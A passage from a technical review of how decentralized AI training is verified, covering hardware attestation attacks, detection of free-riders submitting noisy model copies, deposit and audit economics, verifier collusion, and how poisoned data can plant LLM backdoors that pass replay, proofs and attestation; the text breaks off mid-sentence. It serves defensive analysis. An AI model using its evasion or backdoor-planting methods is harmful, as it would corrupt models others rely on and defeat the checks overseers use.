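This makes physical attacks more serious. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can put an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker can recognize repeated values. Some teams used this to recover attestation keys from Intel server processors. With such a key, a free-rider could submit a noisy copy and sign a false report that the agreed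 program produced it. The attacks also undermine attested GPUs, which depend on a protected main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. That is reasonable for a guarded datacenter, but a project has little protection against a trainer who keeps the server at home, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is.

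Researchers have also found weaknesses that an operator can exploit through software alone. Some are *side channels*, in which the timing of operations or the pattern of memory accesses reveals secret data. Manufacturers can fix many of these with firmware updates. Attestation reports include version numbers, so a verifier can reject a machine that hasn't installed the updates.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead object that a handful of companies own the designs for attested hardware, and that a country may not want an international agreement to depend on a foreign chipmaker. They estimate that hardware built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. Yet their own design may still need attestation. It would use attested network cards until the auditor's network devices are available, and they suggest protected GPUs as a possible way to observe traffic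 inside a server.

### Secrecy, trust and access to hardware

Both methods let a trainer hide its data from the verifier, but only attestation can hide the model from the trainer. An owner could send encrypted weights to a trainer's machine and release the key only after a valid report showed that the agreed program was running there. The program would encrypt the new weights before returning them. This would address the relay's problem of trainers disappearing with the model. A proof of training can't do this, because whoever produces the proof needs the weights.

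Cryptographic proofs require less trust than attested hardware. Their users rely on the cryptography, the software that turns training into constraints, and the program that checks the proof, all of which outsiders can inspect. With attested hardware, anyone who steals a single attestation key can sign false reports until the manufacturer revokes it.

New attacks could also break proofs. Liao's and Liang's systems rely on the elliptic curve BLS12-381, and Valsorda inferred that the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 affect certain elliptic curves. Nothing public shows that BLS12-381 is one of them. If it were, a trainer might be able to open one commitment to two different models. Attestation reports generally carry elliptic-curve signatures, so they could be at risk too. Proof systems built only on hash functions would avoid the problem.

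People with ordinary machines can check either kind of evidence, but few of them could produce it. Attested training needs a GPU with a protected mode and a matching server processor, which rules out most of the consumer machines in Agora. Anyone can rent such hardware from a cloud provider, but the project would then depend on a few large companies again.

A machine doesn't need a manufacturer's approval to produce a cryptographic proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that almost every system that can prove computations at the scale of large language models runs on GPUs. One of the systems it reviews, ZKPoG, manages memory so that large proofs fit on consumer cards. The obstacle is the time proofs take, since a contributor who can finish a training step in a second may need several minutes to prove it.

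## Can a copy with added noise be told from a trained model?

A verifier who could recognize fake training from the weights would have little need for replay, proofs or attestation. Adding noise changes a model's hash, but the noise may not look like the changes training makes. If the difference is easy to detect, checks that take little compute may be enough to keep free-riders out. Otherwise, the verifier has to check the training process or settle for measuring the result.

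Most of the evidence comes from *federated learning*, in which many trainers improve a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the trainers, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. Trainers usually receive the final model whether or not they did any training.

### Updates invented without data

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first study of this kind of free-riding. The task was to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits. In the main tests, 99 trainers were honest, and one had no data and invented its updates.

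The free-rider's simplest option was to submit random numbers. The researchers first tried to detect this with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error is meant to mark an update as unusual, but the free-rider's update had the smallest error of all, probably because the random numbers were so close to zero. A more elaborate detector, DAGMM, also uses the compressed version of each update and the angle between the update and its reconstruction. It detected the free-rider even when the random numbers had the same spread as honest updates.

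A cleverer free-rider can subtract the previous joint model from the current one and submit the difference as its own update. If a weight rose from 0.500 to 0.503 in the last round, the free-rider reports another rise of 0.003. This difference comes from the average of everyone's last updates, so it points in a useful direction even though the free-rider has trained nothing.

DAGMM failed to detect this trick early in training when the server applied less than 30% of the average update each round. The borrowed updates were then much smaller than honest ones, so Lin and colleagues added the spread of each update to the detector's inputs. Even when the free-rider added Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow a bell curve) to give its update a typical spread, the new version detected it.

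The detector did worse when more trainers copied. When 20 of the 100 trainers submitted copied updates with added noise, no threshold separated all of them from the honest trainers.

### Why the joint model still improves

A project might hope to notice free-riders by their effect on the joint model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, show why this can fail. They consider a free-rider who returns the current model, either unchanged or with added noise. If free-riders claim to hold a share *p* of all the data, the server computes

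next model = (1 − *p*) × honest average + *p* × (current model + noise).

If we ignore the noise, the free-riders only slow the model's training. Suppose one weight starts at 0 and honest trainers would move it to 1 in every round. With *p* = 0.5, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. With *p* = 0.9, it goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The weight approaches 1 in both cases, but with *p* = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to come within 1%.

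The noise makes the weight wobble around the target, but the wobble dies out if the noise shrinks over time. Shrinking noise is also harder to tell from honest training, because honest updates usually get smaller as training goes on. Fraboni and colleagues set the size of the noise in round *t* to σ*t*^−γ. The free-rider chooses σ by measuring how much the joint model's weights changed between the first two versions. With σ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the noise is 0.01 in round 1 and 0.001 in round 10.

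A good joint model is weak evidence that everybody helped to train it. In one experiment, five honest trainers and one, five or 45 free-riders took part in training a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. In each case, the final accuracy was within the range seen in 30 runs without free-riders. With five free-riders, the loss fell slightly more slowly. With 45, it fell too slowly for training to finish in a reasonable number of rounds, although accuracy had leveled off long before.

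### Lazy trainers and hidden sequences

If trainers exchange models over a blockchain instead of sending them to a server, a free-rider can also copy another trainer's model. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients*, describe "lazy clients" who do this and add Gaussian noise to hide the copying. They attribute the problem to the lack of any effective way to detect and punish it.

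They also derive an upper limit on how much lazy trainers can harm the joint model. If *M* of the *N* trainers are lazy, copying adds a term to the limit proportional to *M*/*N*, and noise adds one proportional to √*M*/*N*. For six lazy trainers out of 20, these factors are 0.30 and 0.12. The noise factor is smaller because independent noise partly cancels out when the models are averaged, while several copies of one model give extra weight to the data it was trained on.

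Lazy trainers did more damage in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) than free-riders did in the Shakespeare test. When 30% of the trainers were lazy, accuracy fell by 22.1% on pictures of clothing and 19.6% on small photographs. This may be because free-riders who return the old joint model mostly delay progress, whereas lazy trainers who copy another trainer also pull the model toward that trainer's data.

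Ma and colleagues propose that each trainer hide a secret sequence of random-looking numbers in its model before sharing it. The trainer can later search other models for the same sequence. Suppose Alice's model has the weights 0.3, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, and her secret sequence is +1, −1, −1, +1.

1. She multiplies each weight by the matching number in the sequence and adds the results. This gives 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0, so her model does not yet contain the sequence.
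2. She adds a tenth of the sequence to her weights, which become 0.4, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.1. The same sum is now 0.4.
3. Bob copies these weights and adds noise, which gives 0.42, 0.39, −0.52 and −0.08.
4. Alice repeats the calculation on Bob's model and gets 0.47, so she suspects a copy.

With only four weights, an unrelated model could easily give a similar sum by chance. Over thousands of weights, chance matches mostly cancel out, while the contributions from a hidden sequence keep adding up. In the experiments, the sequence covered 25,400 weights and revealed 99.9% of lazy trainers on the clothing pictures and 99.6% on the photographs.

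Those rates required a sequence strong enough to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, meaning the average squared weight was only about twice the average squared value in the sequence. Every honest trainer would therefore have to add considerable noise to its own weights. At 9 decibels, where the ratio is about eight to one, detection fell to 93.1% and 92.5%.

An accuser also needs to show that the sequence is genuine. Alice could frame Bob by building a "secret" sequence from the signs of his weights after seeing them. Publishing a hash of the sequence before anyone shares a model would prevent this.

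Hidden sequences are much less useful in a relay. An owner could hide one in the model it hands out, but an honest trainer starts from that model, so much of the sequence would probably survive training. Finding it would show that the returned model descends from the owner's, which is true of both an honestly trained model and a noisy copy.

### How often each weight changes

A free-rider can copy the result of training more easily than the weight changes that led to it. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore has trainers report how their weights changed during each round. Each trainer keeps a count for every weight in the network's second-to-last layer. After every pass through its data, it calculates the average size of the changes in that layer and adds one to the count of each weight that changed by more than the average. If three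 weights change by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09, the average is 0.04, and only the third weight's count goes up.

Some neurons respond strongly to the data and others hardly at all, so honest training produces an uneven pattern of counts. Honest trainers' patterns tend to resemble each other. A free-rider who adds noise doesn't know which weights should change often.

Chen and colleagues tested this with ten trainers on five datasets. The server gave suspected free-riders a separate model, built only from their own submissions. When one free-rider submitted noisy copies, the best digit-recognition model it could obtain was 9.4% accurate, no better than guessing, compared with 98.3% without the defense. The method detected noisy copies in the first round and borrowed updates in the third, and it worked even when nine of the ten trainers were free-riders. It increased training time by 23.8% on average.

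These free-riders never trained. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tested trainers who work honestly for two rounds and then stop. The 2022 method adds up the counts from all rounds, so honest early counts can hide later cheating. Nakamura also tried using only the current round's counts.

The table gives the range of F1 scores for detecting free-riders across four datasets, each split among the trainers both evenly and unevenly. The F1 score is higher when a method finds more free-riders and makes fewer false accusations, and its maximum is 1.

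| What the free-rider adds to the current model | Counts from all rounds | Current round only |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from a fixed range | 0.194–0.986 | 0.000–0.986 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.166–0.996 | 0.902–0.995 |
| The last change in the joint model | 0.101–0.780 | 0.099–0.698 |
| The last change plus Gaussian noise | 0.099–0.788 | 0.349–0.988 |

The second row shows the results for the noisy copy. The server detected it well in every setting using only the current round. The same check often missed borrowed updates, and its results for random numbers from a fixed range varied from total failure to near perfection.

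Nakamura then designed a stronger disguise. The free-rider divides the joint model's last change into equal parts and pretends to take them one at a time, with fresh noise at each step. This makes the counts look more natural. To detect this, the server computes the patterns a free-rider could make from past joint models and looks for submissions that resemble them. It also checks how much each trainer's pattern differs from the others. The combined method averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, although it assumes that more than half of the trainers are honest.

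Both methods rely on counts that the trainer reports. The server never receives the intermediate weights, so it cannot confirm the counts without rerunning the training. The experiments also used small networks, and large language models may leave different patterns.

### The Llama3-V case

In a 2024 case, investigators had only two models to compare. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is an open model that answers questions about images, developed by the company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) reports that a similar model, Llama3-V, was released on May 29 and that the first public accusation of copying came on June 2. A user called pzc163 pointed out on MiniCPM's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the two models had the same structure and nearly the same code, with different variable names.

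MiniCPM's developers posted their findings on the same page. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with MiniCPM's code after they renamed the parameters. They then tested both models on 1,000 images of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo. The developers had scanned and labeled such images for training but had not published them, so an independent model should not have been able to read the characters.

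Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87% of the images, while no other pair of models in the test agreed on any. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of the mistakes were the same. MiniCPM's developers then added noise to their own model, and the noisy copy gave almost the same results as Llama3-V.

The weights also suggested that Llama3-V was a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with added noise. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two models' weights followed a nearly Gaussian distribution with an average close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. TomoshibiAkira (2024), in *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*, published a short program that lets anyone with both files measure the differences in each table of weights. Two of Llama3-V's authors apologized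 on June 4 and said they would withdraw the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

The case shows that a crude noisy copy can leave clear traces, but most of the evidence would not help a relay tell such a copy from a trained model. The shared mistakes revealed that one model came from the other, but an honest relay trainer also starts from the owner's model and would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

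The weight differences are more relevant. For a weight of about 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014 would change roughly 97% of such weights. In the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning left at least 36% of the weights unchanged, so a change this widespread would look odd after it. The change would look normal after supervised fine-tuning, which sometimes changed more than 99% of the weights.

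### Signs of training and what they cost to fake

Training differs from noise most clearly in the direction of the change. The earlier model with two weights has a loss of 50*x*² + 0.5*y*². At *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 1, the loss is 1 and the gradient is 10 for *x* and 1 for *y*. A training step with a learning rate of 0.001 moves the weights to 0.09 and 0.999 and lowers the loss to about 0.904. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is as likely to move each weight in the wrong direction as in the right one. Because the loss curves upward, a move in the wrong direction raises the loss slightly more than an equal move in the right direction lowers it, so the noise raises the loss by about 0.005 on average.

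Random noise may happen to point in a useful direction when a model has two weights, but it almost never does when the model has 7 billion. For a model with *N* weights, the cosine of the angle between random noise and any direction chosen beforehand is typically about 1/√*N*, or 1 in 84,000 for 7 billion weights. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A verifier with both models could compute the gradient on some suitable text and check whether the returned model moved against it.

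A free-rider can fake this sign by moving the weights in a direction taken from real training, as in federated learning. In a relay that has produced models M1 to M7, a trainer who still has M6 can return M7 + (M7 − M6). This repeats the last trainer's changes without training and might improve the model slightly. A trainer without M6 can compute one real gradient on a small batch and move the weights along it.

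Training also leaves structure within each layer. Suppose a layer receives the inputs 1 and 2, and its two neurons should change in the proportions 3 and 5. For a single token, the gradient multiplies each pair of these numbers:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 6 |
| Neuron B | 5 | 10 |

The second column is exactly twice the first. Adding up the changes from many tokens and steps blurs such regularities but often doesn't remove them, whereas independent noise has none. The size of the changes from training also tends to differ from layer to layer. A free-rider can fake both features by multiplying random columns by random rows and copying the size of each layer's changes from a published fine-tuned model.

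Improvement on assigned data is harder to fake, so Gauntlet compares each trainer's effect on assigned and random data. A free-rider has to learn something from the assigned examples but may not need all of them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes free-riders who train on only a small part of their data to save computation. The first part of a run often produces a disproportionately large share of the improvement, so such a trainer can produce a real update with a plausible direction and structure.

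We can estimate the savings for the earlier example of fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens by assuming that the run has 1,000 steps.

| What the verifier checks | A cheap way to pass | Computation, compared with honest training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Add noise | About 1 part in 60 million |
| Direction of the change | Repeat the previous trainer's changes | About 1 part in 30 million |
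| Direction on new text | Compute one real gradient and follow it | 1 part in 1,000 |
| Lower loss on assigned data | Train on a twentieth of the data | 1 part in 20 |

The last two methods won't always work. One gradient from a small batch may not match the verifier's text well, and a twentieth of the training may not lower the loss enough. But a free-rider can run any published test privately and adjust the model until it passes. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the test data after the trainer commits, but it is then measuring results again rather than checking the work.

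### One returned model instead of many

In federated learning, the verifier has far more to compare than in a relay. Lin and colleagues could compare the free-rider's update with 99 honest ones from the same round. Other methods use a trainer's history. For example, *Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a system for underground mines that checks for added noise by measuring how much each site's updates vary over the last five rounds.

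A relay trainer may return one model and never take part again. In the simulation by Duan and colleagues, an owner has at most four trainers. They use different data and may choose different learning rates, so an unusual update may come from unusual data. If two of the four are free-riders, the verifier can't rely on an honest majority.

The verifier could train the old model several times on public data to see roughly what changes from honest training look like, but the results would apply only to similar data and settings. If the trainer revealed its actual data and settings, the verifier could replay part of the run instead, which would be stronger evidence.

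The relay encrypts the returned models, so only the miner with the private key could check them for signs of noise before the deposits go back. Lin and colleagues foresaw a similar problem in federated learning, where some systems hide individual updates from the server to protect the trainers' data.

An owner who keeps the earlier models can at least check for borrowed changes by comparing the direction of the returned model's change with that of M7 − M6. Noise doesn't easily hide the borrowed direction. Even if the noise moves the weights ten times as far as the borrowed change does, the cosine is still about 0.1, thousands of times larger than chance would produce. However, an honest trainer with similar data may also move the weights in much the same direction as the last trainer did, and the owner would have only a few honest changes to help judge how much similarity is suspicious.

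## How much checking and how large a deposit deter cheating?

No low-compute test reliably recognizes a noisy copy, so a verifier has to use computation to replay the training or score the result. Most projects therefore check only part of the work and discourage cheating with the threat of a lost payment or deposit. Whether this threat can replace thorough checking depends mainly on how often a cheater would pass.

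### The odds of finding a fake interval

Suppose a trainer commits to 1,000 intervals of training but fakes *F* of them. The verifier opens *q* intervals at random and recognizes any fake among them. The chance that it opens no fakes is

C(1,000 − *F*, *q*) / C(1,000, *q*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For small *q*, this is close to (1 − *F*/1,000)^*q*. If the trainer skipped a tenth of the work and the verifier opens 20 intervals, the chance is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the verifier finds the cheating about 88% of the time.

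| Fake intervals | 20 opened | 50 opened | 200 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |

Making a training run longer barely changes the chance of catching a trainer that skips a fixed share of the work. If a trainer skips 10% of the intervals in a million-interval run, checking 20 intervals still exposes it about 88% of the time. But a saboteur who tampers with only one of the million intervals would almost certainly escape detection.

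A lazy trainer also has little reason to skip only a few intervals. Skipping one in 1,000 saves 0.1% of the work but carries a 2% risk of losing the whole payment. This trade-off doesn't deter a saboteur, who isn't trying to save work.

### When losing the payment is enough

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme based on this trade-off that doesn't try to detect all cheating. The paper calls a scheme *incentive-secure* if a trainer earns the most, on average, by doing all the work.

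Suppose the payment is twice the cost of training and a trusted verifier checks one randomly chosen stage. A trainer who honestly completes half the stages has a 50% chance of being paid. Its expected payment equals the full training cost and it spends half that, leaving an expected profit of half the training cost. An honest trainer's profit is the full training cost, so one check makes honesty more profitable even without a deposit.

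In Zhao and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers, with the same payment, checking ten or more of 1,000 stages made cheating unprofitable unless the trainer did at least 90% of the work. Their general proof also covers trainers who race each other and could skip work to finish first. The number of checks that guarantees honesty grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages if there is no deposit, and stays constant if the deposit is about as large as the payment.

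The proof assumes that an honest replay reproduces the trainer's exact weights. Where hardware differs, Zhao and colleagues suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, but they ran their experiments on a single computer.

### The deposit in the relay

A trainer in DeRelayL must put down a deposit larger than the model's value, because it receives the model before doing any work. Withholding payment alone wouldn't deter it from taking the model and disappearing. Duan and colleagues measure the model's value by how many versions the trainer is behind. If each version is worth one coin, a trainer that has version 3 and receives version 8 gains five coins' worth of value. With a deposit of six coins, it would lose one coin overall by disappearing with the model.

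The auction can violate this condition. In the simulation, trainers who can afford it bid one coin more than the number of versions they are behind. Suppose an owner has room for two trainers, one ten versions behind and the other four. They bid 11 and 5 coins. The first trainer deposits only the next-highest bid, which is five coins, for a model worth ten to it.

Even a large enough deposit may not deter a noisy copy, because the condition assumes that a trainer who skips the work always forfeits. Let *v* be the value of the received model and *b* the deposit, and suppose a noisy copy ranks well enough to keep the deposit with probability *p*. Leaving out transfer costs and later rewards, the free-rider's expected profit is

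*v* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The break-even deposit is therefore *v*/(1 − *p*), not *v*. For a model worth 10 coins, this deposit is 10 coins if noisy copies never pass, 20 if they pass half the time, and 100 if they pass 90% of the time.

Honest trainers can lose their deposits too. Suppose they keep them with probability *h*, spend *c* on training and gain *g* from having a better model. Their expected profit is *v* + *g* − *c* − (1 − *h*)*b*. Subtracting the free-rider's profit gives the advantage of honesty:

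(*h* − *p*)*b* − (*c* − *g*).

The model's value cancels out because both trainers receive it. Each extra coin of deposit increases the advantage of honesty only by the difference between the two pass rates. The table gives an example with *v* = 10, *c* = 3 and *g* = 1.

| Honest trainer keeps deposit | Noisy copy keeps deposit | Deposit above which honesty pays better | Honest profit, deposit of 20 | Free-rider's profit, deposit of 20 |
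|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.2 | 7 | −9 |
| 70% | 30% | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| 55% | 45% | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 50% | none | −2 | 0 |

The earlier example of a 100-question test is close to the second row. The honest trainer beat a noisy copy 68% of the time and tied 10% of the time. If only one of them can keep its deposit and a coin toss settles ties, the honest trainer passes 73% of the time and the copy passes 27% of the time.

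In the last row, the test can't distinguish copying from honest training, so no deposit makes honest training more profitable than copying. A deposit above 20 would make copying unprofitable, but honest trainers would lose even more and would probably leave first.

### The same condition for sampled replay

*OVIG* derives a similar condition for its audits of outsourced fine-tuning. Honest training pays better when

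(detection rate − false rejection rate) × (payment + deposit) > cost saved + (1 − detection rate) × outside gain.

The first bracket is again the difference between the pass rates of honest and dishonest trainers. The payment appears beside the deposit because a rejected trainer loses both. The outside gain is what the cheater earns elsewhere if the altered model is accepted, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor.

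*OVIG* gives these figures for a run of 500 intervals and a committee of five:

| Intervals audited | Total committee cost | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 |

Each deposit is close to $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's cost. The audited share is the chance of detecting a single fake interval. The committee's costs imply that replaying the whole run once would cost about $25. The researchers therefore seem to have combined the savings from skipping the entire run with the chance of detecting a single fake interval.

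That is more caution than is needed against trainers who merely skip work. A trainer who skipped a tenth of the intervals would save about $2.40 but fail a 5% audit about 93% of the time. Losing a payment that covered the cost of training would be enough to deter them.

Large deposits also put honest trainers at risk. At the 0.5% false rejection rate that *OVIG* assumes for a whole task, an honest trainer would lose about $2.50 of a $493 deposit on average. If one honest audit in ten failed, as in the less favorable earlier estimate, the average loss would be about $49, or twice the cost of the run. Even a trainer certain to pass would have to lock up many times the cost of the run, which could exclude people who have a GPU but little cash.

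### Why verifiers stop checking

These calculations assume that verifiers do their work, but they may not, because of what Zhao and colleagues call the *verifier's dilemma*. If checking works, no rational trainer cheats, so a verifier can save money by approving everything without looking. Once verifiers do this, cheating becomes profitable again. Some Bittensor validators have already skipped evaluations to save money.

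A project could reward verifiers for each successful challenge, but this encourages checking only while enough trainers cheat. If a check costs $6 and finding a cheater pays $100, checking is profitable only when more than 6% of trainers cheat. Below that level, verifiers lose money by checking, so they stop, and cheating can rise again.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar criticism of opML, an earlier system that relies on financial incentives. They say that its fixed penalties keep verifiers honest only if some minimum share of trainers cheat. Another system, Proof of Sampling, checks only rarely, which they say requires large deposits and leaves much cheating undetected.

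They also prove, more generally, that if checking costs anything and verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can make it stable for both trainers and verifiers to be honest. When every trainer is honest, "success" is always the right report, so a verifier can give it without checking.

Verifiers may also skip some of their assigned checks. Zhao and colleagues modeled verifiers who were supposed to check 50 stages, with some trainers faking a tenth of their work. Checking 20 to 30 stages was enough to find most of the cheating, so a verifier had little reason to check the rest.

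### Planting something to find

A project can plant deliberate errors so that verifiers always have something to find. Planting whole fake runs doesn't work well, because a verifier can recognize a completely fake run by checking one stage, and a mostly honest fake takes nearly as much computation as real training.

Zhao and colleagues instead introduced the secret flags that Cao and colleagues later adapted for SEDULity. The trainer does all the work but trains some stages with one of two alternative random seeds, and the verifiers must identify which seed it used.

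Suppose replaying a stage costs $1, a fifth of the stages have flags, and finding a flag pays $12. Under the rules, a wrong report costs twice that reward. A verifier who checks a stage earns $2.40 on average and spends about $1.20, because a flagged stage needs a second attempt. A verifier who reports "normal" without checking loses $4.80 on average.

In the experiments, each of five verifiers checked 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% of the training time per verifier, or about 31% in total. The rewards could cost more than this computation. At $12 per flag, the five verifiers would earn about $600 for checking a run that cost $1,000 to train. Checking ten stages each would reduce their earnings to $120.

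The proof that verifiers will check also assumes that few trainers cheat, at most about 3.6% with these numbers. An honest verifier who replays a fake stage finds that the normal seed doesn't match, tries one of the flags and, if that flag doesn't match either, reports the other. That report is a guess, and a wrong one can lead to a fine.

### Collusion and false identities

A cheater can exploit this guessing by labeling a fake stage as flagged. Each honest verifier then has a 50% chance of reporting the same flag as the trainer. The stage passes if at least three of the five verifiers agree with the trainer, so they detect the fake half the time.

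Zhao and colleagues calculate that one colluding verifier lowers the detection rate to 5/16, and two lower it to 1/8. To compensate, the group would have to check 60% more stages with one colluding verifier and 300% more with two. With three, every fake passes, so extra checks don't help.

In Cao and colleagues' SEDULity system, if a verifier and the trainer disagree about a flag, other members of the group replay the stage using the flag the trainer reveals. The system then punishes whichever of the two was wrong. This settles disagreements with evidence, but it still needs honest members in the group.

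One person can also pose as many verifiers. Suppose an attacker controls a fifth of all verifier identities and the project picks five at random. The attacker gets a majority about 5.8% of the time. With a third of the identities, this rises to 21%. If the project picked 21 verifiers instead, an attacker with a fifth of the identities would get a majority only about 0.1% of the time, but checking would take more than four times as much work.

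If identities are free, an attacker can create enough of them to control almost any committee. Cao and colleagues therefore require a deposit for each identity and assign verifiers to groups using a block hash, which is hard to predict. They note that an attacker could still register many identities at once when few other people are joining, but would have to lock up a large amount of money.

In the relay, an owner could also cheat by training its own model under a second name and returning a noisy copy. It would gain no new model, but if the copy ranked well, the owner would get both deposits back and earn a citation reward. In the simulation, that reward is one coin, while an owner's total deposit budget is 0.001 coins. The owner could keep the trainer's deposit small by accepting a low bid from itself.

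Duan and colleagues rely on an honest majority of miners and argue that even an attacker with most of the mining power would gain little, because the system's value lies in its models. That seems too optimistic, since such an attacker could approve its own noisy copies, recover its deposits and keep each new model it received.

If honest participants abandon the attacker's blocks, the ledger splits, and a trainer could then pledge the same coins on both branches and receive two models. Duan and colleagues consider this harmless because both models would come from the same round and be about equally good.

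### Cheaters paid from outside

Deposits work worst against someone who has a lot to gain elsewhere. Suppose a saboteur would earn $10,000 by tampering with one interval out of 1,000. If the verifier opens 20, the saboteur has a 98% chance of success. Leaving out false rejections and the small saving in work, the payment and deposit together would have to exceed

$10,000 × 0.98 / 0.02 = $490,000.

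Opening 500 intervals would reduce this to $10,000, but the verifier would have to replay half the run.

Zhao and colleagues leave outside gains largely to future work. They suggest adding methods that detect unusual training data or updates, so that corrupting a few epochs doesn't seriously damage the model. But a saboteur may not need to damage the model generally. In the targeted attacks from *OVIG*, interfering with only 100 of the run's 10,000 steps was enough to change one answer. If those 100 steps filled ten of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who checked 20 intervals at random would miss them about 82% of the time.

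## What faithful execution leaves unproved about data and behaviour

Replay, proofs of training and attestation all check that the trainer ran the stated computation on the stated data, but they don't check whether the data are any good. A saboteur who secretly tampers with a few intervals risks being caught if the verifier reruns them, but one who puts harmful material in the declared training data can pass even if the verifier reruns every step.

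A hash or Merkle root fixes which records belong to the dataset, but it doesn't prove that those records are accurate or that the trainer had the right to use them.

### A poisoned run that passes every check

*Poisoned* records can give a model a *backdoor*, which makes it misbehave only when a particular word or phrase, the *trigger*, appears in its input. For example, a trainer might commit to a dataset of one million records, 250 of which contain a made-up word immediately followed by a string of gibberish.

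One batch contains four records, the last of which is poisoned. Their gradients for a certain weight are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6. The average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.4980. A verifier who reruns the step on the same four records also gets 0.4980 and accepts the update. If the trainer had left out the poisoned record, the weight would have become about 0.4993, and a verifier doing an exact rerun would have rejected it.

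A proof of training would show that 0.4980 follows from the committed records, and attested hardware would sign a report containing the right data hash. The finished model would probably also do well on a hidden test, since the test is unlikely to contain the made-up word.

The verifier could read some of the data. A random sample of 1,000 records would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the poisoned ones, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 12,000. Gibberish is easy to notice, but other poisoned records may look ordinary. If the data are private, the verifier can't read them at all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want trainers to be able to prove that hidden data went through a stated filter, but the data could still contain poisoned records that the filter failed to detect.

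The commitment is more useful after someone discovers the backdoor. Investigators can then demand the committed records, and the trainer can't substitute clean ones.

### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the larger models saw far more clean text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

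For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper cautions that gibberish is a simple target. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something complicated, such as stealing data, or that they would work on much larger frontier models. Fine-tuning seems vulnerable too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which small numbers of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, planted backdoors at that stage.

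A relay trainer brings its own data, so it could plant a backdoor without breaking any rule about how to train. If it declared 250 poisoned records along with the rest of its data, rerunning its training steps would never expose them. Leaving them out of the declared data would be riskier, because a verifier who reran 1% of the steps would expose them about 92% of the time if they were spread over 250 steps.

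### Proof of training data

Inspecting the data is useful only if the trainer really used them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a method for showing this a *proof of training data*. They expect auditors to use it to choose better tests. For example, if the data include instructions for exploiting software, an auditor would know to test the model's hacking skills.

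The task is harder than the one Proof-of-Learning addresses, which is only to stop forgers who want to save computation. A trainer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more computation than honest training takes.

#### The memorization test

Just after training on a text, a language model predicts it a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. The effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it for a record at a given checkpoint as

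memorization = average loss on unseen records − loss on this record.

Suppose that before a stretch of training, the average loss on unseen records is 3.22 and the loss on one declared record is 3.21. The record's memorization is the difference, 0.01. After the stretch, the two losses are 3.20 and 3.10, so memorization has risen to 0.10. The increase of 0.09 suggests that the trainer used the record in that stretch. If the trainer had invented the later checkpoint, memorization would usually not rise like this.

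The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. It calculates the jumps for unseen records and notes the level that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. If the trainer used everything it declared, few of the declared records should fall below this level, say 1%. If it skipped half of them, the skipped half will behave like unseen records, and a tenth of that half will fall below. The total is then

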